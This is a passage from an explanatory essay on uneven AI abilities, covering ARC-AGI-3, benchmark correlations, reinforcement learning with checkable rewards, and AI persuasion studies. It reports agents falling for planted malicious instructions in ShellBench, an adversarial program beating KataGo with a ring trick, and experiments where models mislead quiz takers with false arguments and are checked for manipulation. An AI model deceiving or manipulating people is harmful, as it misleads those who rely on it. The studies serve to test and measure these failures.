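ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. At its release in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The scoring rule might partly explain these low scores. It divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as people gets only 1% for the level.

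But the rule can't explain scores that low. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the easy first level, in as many actions as a human, still scores 6.7%. If it takes five times as many, the point at which the testers cut off a run, it scores about 0.3%. The March models must have failed to get beyond the opening of most games.

Some of this failure was due to the test setup. The benchmark's paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness, software that manages a model's memory, tools and strategy. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with a simpler change, which let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long. It then solved all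 six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved any beyond the first.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% when its reasoning was preserved and about 30 points lower when it was not.

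It is debatable which setup is fairer. The standard one treats all developers' models alike, but people remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that removes this memory from a model partly measures the effect of forgetting. Either way, the gap that looked almost total in March had closed by autumn, at least for one developer's models.

Models have also improved quickly at paid work, though they remain further from human level there. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often their results are judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, scored 41.3%. At launch, Anthropic reported that the same model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert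 questions from many academic fields.

The 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index measure different things, so the difference between them is not the size of the unevenness. No single person knows enough subjects to score near 74% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as good as the first would presumably match the first one's work in only some projects, perhaps half or more. Judging by these scores, the model seems far beyond any individual in breadth of academic knowledge and still somewhat below a professional at finishing a commissioned job. Converting the scores into z-scores would require data on how much human professionals vary, which neither percentage provides.

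Abilities are similarly uneven in routine office work. ShellBench, from the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, has 100 tasks such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and booking venues. The files include outdated records and sometimes planted malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first of twelve models, completing 62.5% of tasks. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. Office workers would also fall for some of these traps, so these results alone do not show that Astra performs worse than they would. But Astra failed more than a third of the tasks, even though it plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly.

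### Easy questions

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy tasks that models get wrong, whereas most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest task a model can do. In one task, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

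The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants of it. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts.

The researchers then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five succeeded at least once in every family, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

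Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. People also make careless mistakes, so a perfect record would be too strict a standard for them as well. Because the seeds had already caused at least one model to fail, the results show that such failures exist and persist, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. Still, a 3% error rate on questions this easy is high for anyone who wants to leave a model running unattended.

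The failures are concentrated in vision. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments about pictures, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as the direction a person was facing, 41% to missing something the picture implied, and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. This is close to what Moravec described in 1988, although today's models see far better than the machines of that time.

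Different models also tend to fail in the same way. On tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that five or more models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Taking a majority vote among several models would therefore catch fewer errors than one might hope.

Models' abilities are uneven even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks visual perception into separate abilities and finds that models' accuracy at counting ranges from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rises. Counting is among the six hardest abilities in the benchmark, so these figures apply to difficult pictures, not to counting a few everyday objects. The ranking of models also changes from one ability to the next. GPT-6 Astra is stronger overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but weaker on colour perception. A single score for vision could therefore mislead someone choosing a model to read colour-coded charts.

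### Gaps in taste and judgment

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who was one of the researchers in the 2023 consulting experiment, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a series of open-ended jobs in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable almost qualifies. He writes that its remaining shortcomings are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

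In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, and neither Mollick's checks nor those of other AI systems found a major error. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game in which users rang bells. When Mollick asked it to explain the rhythm of a poem, it wrote confident interpretations that did not take into account what Auden had said about the work. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them itself.

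Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year with 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter that would use the agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launch, partly because he doubted that the model could deliver what customers would pay for, so he did not test whether it could run the business.

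These are one person's impressions, and Mollick admits he can't always tell whether the model lacks taste or his instructions were unclear. His claim about simple errors is also too broad, since *Humanity's First Exam* appeared two weeks later and found many of them in images. Most of his examples involved text and code, where such errors have become rarer. If he is right about those areas, checking against an answer key would seldom reveal the weaknesses that remain, such as how boring the Auden website was.

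### A weakness inside a superhuman ability

A single, well-measured ability can be uneven. By 2022 the Go program KataGo was stronger than any human player and had shown no weakness against strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They had it play huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning.

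The attacker found a strategy that strong players would normally never try. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

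Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, by KataGo's developers, was to train it on positions from the known attack. The researchers added a second, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other, and a third, a new Go program built on a different kind of neural network. The first two helped against the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended systems in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively.

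KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, because it beats every person who plays in the usual way. Nobody knew the claim needed that condition until someone went looking for an exception. A win rate is an average over the opponents a program happens to meet, so it can be close to 100% even if the program handles some positions worse than a beginner would.

Language models are much broader than Go programs, so there are more areas where such weaknesses could go unnoticed. These weaknesses may also be easier to repair, since a general model can reason about an unfamiliar trick in words, which KataGo can't. The Go result shows that superhuman average performance and heavy training against known failures don't rule out further failures, but it doesn't establish how robust current models are.

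### Is the unevenness temporary?

Recent progress is the best argument that this unevenness is temporary. Models went from almost nothing to a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, and from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in about a year. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was built to show where people still beat AI, but that claim is now crossed out on its website. The human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people, but even this rough baseline shows that much of the old gap has closed. Morris and colleagues describe a stronger version of this view, in which a sufficiently advanced AI would direct its own learning and remove its remaining relative weaknesses.

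They themselves expect jaggedness to last. One reason could be how models learn. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people and that this is a fundamental problem. One of her examples is a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Current models seldom make this mistake, but developers may have fixed this particular weakness without changing how the models generalise.

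According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers the relevant knowledge and there is an exact way to check their answers. The paper considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise label for dependence on task-specific training. On this account, abilities improve in the order in which companies find it profitable to collect data and build automatic checks. Programming came early because tests take few resources to run, while taste in web design would come late, if at all.

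Astra's success on private games it had not seen is some evidence against this account. ARC Prize observed it working out the rules of each game and inventing shorthand to keep track of them, which looks like real adaptation. But the benchmark's designers had warned that training on large numbers of similar games could raise scores without improving anything else, and a high score alone doesn't rule that out. Astra's more modest result on office tasks is consistent with either explanation.

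Much of the disagreement comes from treating two predictions as one. The first is that AI systems will stop being worse than people at particular things. The record supports this for weaknesses that someone has measured, because a published failure gives developers a target. The exceptions so far are Go programs under attack and parts of vision. The second prediction is that AI systems' overall mix of strengths and weaknesses will come to resemble that of people. The evidence for this is much weaker, since developers have little reason to work on weaknesses that no test reveals and may not notice untested strengths, including dangerous ones.

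The jaggedness index can't settle the second prediction for very capable systems because it clips scores at a limit. A model might be 4 standard deviations better than people at negotiating and 40 better at programming. With a limit of 3, both abilities would count as 3, so J would be 0 and the model would be rated perfectly smooth. A higher limit would show the difference, but only if the tests could still measure performance that far above the best people.

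## Do high scores in tested domains predict ability in untested ones?

Nobody can test a model on everything, so developers, customers and regulators infer many of its abilities from its scores on tests of other abilities. This is reasonable because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, including benchmarks that seem unrelated. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared the rankings of the same models on about 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

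Someone who knows only a model's coding scores can guess fairly well where it ranks in mathematics. It is much less clear whether those scores also predict abilities that have no benchmark, such as calming an angry client.

### A general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general ability, g, contributed to performance in all of them.

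To look for a general factor in AI models, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They usually rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first principal component. If every benchmark has a positive weight and the sum captures a large share of the variation, one number per model summarises the table well, and researchers call the sum a general factor.

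The share of variance that the first component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. That is one third for three uncorrelated benchmarks, the same as any one of them would capture alone, and 80% for three benchmarks with correlations of 0.7.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this idea into a scale for comparing models released years apart. Such models have often taken no test in common, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, solves this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of a model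 on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% on one that is one unit easier, and 27% on one that is one unit harder. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores make it possible to compare the other two.

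Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning on its own. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what a single number leaves out of models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance in scores, with similar positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software over many steps but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise. However, many models lacked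 scores on some benchmarks, and the analysis filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Both worlds produce nearly the same table of scores, but untested abilities would improve automatically in a deep world and might not improve at all in a contingent one. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

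### Predicting success on new questions

A finer method is to rate each question by what it requires. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other minds. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and currently ends at "5 or more". The story about Sally's marble, for example, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

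The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that typically require only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It got 13.3% on the hard version of an olympiad benchmark, where the required levels are around 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but neither score alone would have predicted the other.

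The team then trained a simple program to predict, from the ratings alone, which questions a model would get right. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of its training, and 75% when the whole benchmark was new. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. A second program that used the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell further behind as the material became less familiar.

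This is the best evidence so far that test results can predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. But the new benchmarks were all sets of written questions with answer keys. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that the results for understanding other minds rest on only about 300 questions, because AI conferences had produced so few good benchmarks for it. Predictions on new benchmarks also worsened more for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, than for other models. Developers now rely on reasoning models, and even the most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, is long out of date.

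### What a correlation of 0.8 allows

Even when tested and untested abilities are strongly correlated, a model can be much better or worse at the untested ones than its scores suggest. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above the average model on tested abilities, and the correlation between these and some untested ability is 0.8. Assume that the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning each has a bell curve and they rise together in a straight line, with scatter around it.

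The best guess for the untested ability is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. This is below 2 because part of any outstanding score comes from factors the two abilities don't share. The standard deviation around this guess is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A value of 2 is two thirds of that standard deviation above the guess, so the model has about a 25% chance of being better at the untested ability than at the tested ones. It has a 16% chance of being less than 1 standard deviation above average at the untested ability.

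With several untested abilities, surprises in both directions become likely. If ten of them each have this correlation with the tested abilities and are otherwise unrelated to each other, there is a 94% chance that at least one is above 2 and an 82% chance that at least one is below 1.

The "average" in this calculation is the average model, so a correlation between benchmarks predicts how a model ranks among other models, not how it compares with people. The model's chance of beating human experts depends on where they would fall on the scale for the untested ability, and finding that out requires testing them. The chance is 7% if they would be at 2.5 and 97% if they would be at 0.5.

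### Why the true correlation may be lower

All known correlations are between abilities that someone has tested. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 correlation between categories mostly describes closely related fields. The index's formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as WebDev Arena, where people choose between two websites. This excluded some of the few measures that depend on human taste.

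The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. The group METR has measured how long a task AI models can complete, for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order, as Epoch AI itself points out. Someone choosing between this year's leading models faces a much narrower range. If the spread of tested ability shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, and the scatter stays the same, a correlation of r falls to

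ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.8 and the spread is half the original, the correlation falls to about 0.55. The table shows how this changes predictions for a model 2 standard deviations above its group's average.

| Correlation with the untested ability | Best guess | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of falling below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 14% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 84% |

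Epoch AI suggests testing this by building a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on other benchmarks, but it sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for that model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also get more attention, so the known exceptions to the correlation are not a fair sample.

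### Training on answers a program can check

The way developers now train models gives a more specific reason for doubt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts that scored better than expected more likely. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a correct attempt counts as +0.7 and a wrong one as −0.3. Over many rounds, the model acquires whatever habits lead to correct answers. A confusing explanation gets the same score as a clear one if both end in the same answer.

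A program that can mark test answers can also mark training answers, so developers can raise many benchmark scores by training on similar tasks. Abilities that no program can mark improve only as far as this training carries over to them. The rising benchmark scores would still correlate strongly with one another, so they would not show that other abilities were falling behind.

Trends in capability loosely fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, to roughly two or three times the earlier pace. All three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score WeirdML too, so a checkable answer alone doesn't guarantee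 fast progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

### How far the training carries over

Researchers can test this directly on small open models by comparing a model before and after training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 18 models. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the fields it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere, with very large differences between models. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge questions in fields such as law, finance and medicine. The researchers also trained a small model on mathematics alone, and it improved at code but got worse at the knowledge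 questions.

Huan, Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They used reinforcement learning on mathematics alone to train a model with 14 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the one Hu and colleagues trained. Its average score rose from 28% to 54% in mathematics, from 30% to 51% on other reasoning tasks, and from 46% to 53% on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Two thirds of the gain on other reasoning tasks came from a single planning test on which the model had scored only 10.7% before this training, perhaps partly because it did not answer in the expected form. But the results depended heavily on the training method, and when the researchers trained the same model to imitate worked solutions instead, its average on the tasks that need little reasoning fell below 30%.

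These tests all have answer keys, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also measured open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, an AI trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored its answers. An AI judge then compared each copy's conversational answers with those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length.

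| Training | Score on a mathematics test | Conversations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The mathematics training also improved conversation, though some of that gain may only reflect an untrained model learning to give a proper answer. The gain then levelled off. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, won 30.3% of its conversations. The judge was an AI and may favour some of the same qualities as the reward model, but the chat-trained copy also led on a second conversation test, even after the scoring discounted length and formatting.

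These experiments suggest that training on checkable tasks helps most with tasks that need similar reasoning, helps somewhat with open-ended ones, and can harm performance in fields that depend on knowledge. Leading models are far larger and train on a much wider mix, so they may generalise better. Epoch AI reports that AI systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, and developers are unlikely to have trained on those puzzles. On MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding programs, it reports that AI systems do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at questions about other minds, which is closer to an untested ability, though this test also had few questions. Epoch AI considers it possible, but not settled, that reinforcement learning has begun to improve everything at once.

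### Rising tides and crashing waves

Improvement on tested tasks is a better guide to untested ones if progress is broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether AI abilities rise gradually across many tasks, like a tide, or surge on a narrow set at a time, like a wave. The researchers wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 work tasks from O\*NET and gave them to 41 models. Workers with experience of the tasks rated the responses, giving over 60,000 ratings in total. A response counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

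In the MIT data, success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeeded at 60% of tasks of one length, they succeeded at about 53% of tasks that take a person ten times as long. With the slope that the researchers found in METR's data, which come mainly from programming and research tasks, the second figure would be about 34%. A modest improvement in models therefore moves tasks of a certain length from mostly failed to mostly solved in METR's data, but raises success rates a little at all lengths in the MIT data. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models went from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, from management to office support.

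The study is good evidence for the inference, because human judges rated open-ended work in fields that benchmarks neglect. But it measures progress by task length, and progress on individual tasks could still be abrupt. Suppose each task goes from impossible to easy once models reach some level of ability, and that level has little to do with the task's length. The average over thousands of such tasks would rise smoothly, even though workers who do any one of them would see a sudden change. The study had at most two examples of each task and tested each example on five models, which is too few to track progress on a single task over time.

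The tasks also had to fit in a prompt that supplied all the necessary information, with answers of up to 700 words. This excluded editing files, using software and dealing with people over several exchanges. GPT-4 had already screened out tasks where it estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time. MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Models of the same period produced acceptable work on most self-contained tasks but almost never completed a whole commission. In 2025, anyone who judged freelance ability from the self-contained tasks would have greatly overestimated it, though AI has since become much better at such projects.

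### When the inference holds

High scores best predict ability on an untested task when the task demands similar skills to tested ones and developers train for it in similar ways, as with a new set of science questions or an unfamiliar programming language. Scores also predict more when the gap between models is large. A model several years newer than another is very probably better at nearly everything people use language models for, tested or not. When two leading models come out in the same month, a small difference in their benchmark scores predicts little about an ability that no benchmark covers.

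The inference is weakest when developers can improve either the ability or the benchmark scores without improving the other. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the two trained copies' mathematics scores differed by less than one point, but the copy trained on chat won about 61% of its conversations and the copy trained on mathematics won 30%. Someone who assumed that equal scores meant equal ability would have overestimated the mathematics-trained copy after talking only to the chat-trained one, or underestimated the chat-trained copy after talking only to the other.

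## Are AI systems superhuman at persuasion?

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, so they have tested it more thoroughly than most abilities that a program can't grade. In an experiment published in June 2026, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that persuasion is a rare case where people can compare such results with events outside the laboratory, and argues that the two don't match.

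*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes what people believe, feel or do, which includes both honest arguments and lies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats influence that gets around this inspection as manipulation. Deception, which means leading someone to believe something false, is one form of manipulation, but flattery, guilt and time pressure can also manipulate people without any false statements.

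Most experiments measure how much people were persuaded but not whether the persuader was fair to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an attempt to measure both, by checking a model's messages for manipulative cues and testing for effects on people's attitudes and behaviour. Its case study is Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### How researchers measure it

The most common measure of persuasion is attitude change. People rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. A control group chats about something unrelated, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, adjusting for each person's first rating. This method can detect small effects, but the ratings have no consequences for the participants, so they may not reveal much about what people would do.

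Other experiments use a quiz in which the persuader argues for one of two answers, and the researchers count how often quiz takers choose that answer. Because one answer is correct, the researchers can compare honest persuasion with deception. Quiz takers lose money if they are persuaded to choose the wrong answer.

Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition or give money away. This is closest to what campaigners and fraudsters want, but the actions studied so far have required little effort or money.

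### Debates and quizzes against ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 short online debates with 900 people (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

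When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812). Without the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, which means GPT-4 was the more persuasive about 55% of the time, and this difference could easily have been chance.

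The paper originally reported that the personal information significantly improved GPT-4's performance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not that the data made it more persuasive.

GPT-4's win was also modest, since it came partly from avoiding a backlash. In all the other conditions, debating tended to push people further towards the side they were arguing. On topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant. Its human opponents were ordinary participants who typed under a time limit and were not rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

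Liu and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 354 human persuaders, who earned a bonus for steering quiz takers towards an assigned answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and did not know whether their partner was human.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
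| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than the paid humans only at misleading people, and its overall lead was not statistically significant.

Claude's advantage also shrank over the course of the quiz. Its lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, mainly because people stopped believing its false arguments. After quiz takers had seen through a false argument, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Studies in this field usually test a single conversation on a single topic, which would miss this effect.

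*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The studies used different models, formats and topics, so the average is a poor guide to newer models in live conversation.

### Debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The AI systems included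 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average shift in views, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 people, no preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 top performers from 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
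| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same people, about eight hours of training | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructed to persuade with information | about 12.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No human persuader matched the average effect of the AI conversations. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

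In this study, AI is superhuman compared with elite debaters and professional canvassers at changing a stranger's stated opinion in a short typed conversation. Earlier studies could not support nearly so strong a claim. However, debaters and canvassers may not be the best human persuaders for this task. Debaters train to impress judges, and the canvassers had learned by talking to people, with a median of about 10,000 conversations each. When typing, they did no better than the best crowd workers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

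The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of two points from a 15-minute conversation is remarkable, but about 85% of the AI systems' original effect had disappeared.

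### Speed and quantity

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems write at the debaters' length and speed, those systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

This suggests that the AI systems had more arguments, not better ones. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

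These results could overstate or understate the AI systems' advantage. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so debaters could not use prepared material as a real campaigner would, and the gap at full speed may be too large. The slowed AI systems were still instructed to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that benefits from long messages. With instructions designed for short messages, they might have beaten the debaters instead of tying with them.

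*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had also pointed to information. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasion more than personalising the arguments or using a bigger model. Simon puts the average effect at around 10 points and reports that a conversation worked 41% to 52% better than a single written message. The study compared AI conversations with a control group, so it doesn't establish whether the models were better than human persuaders.

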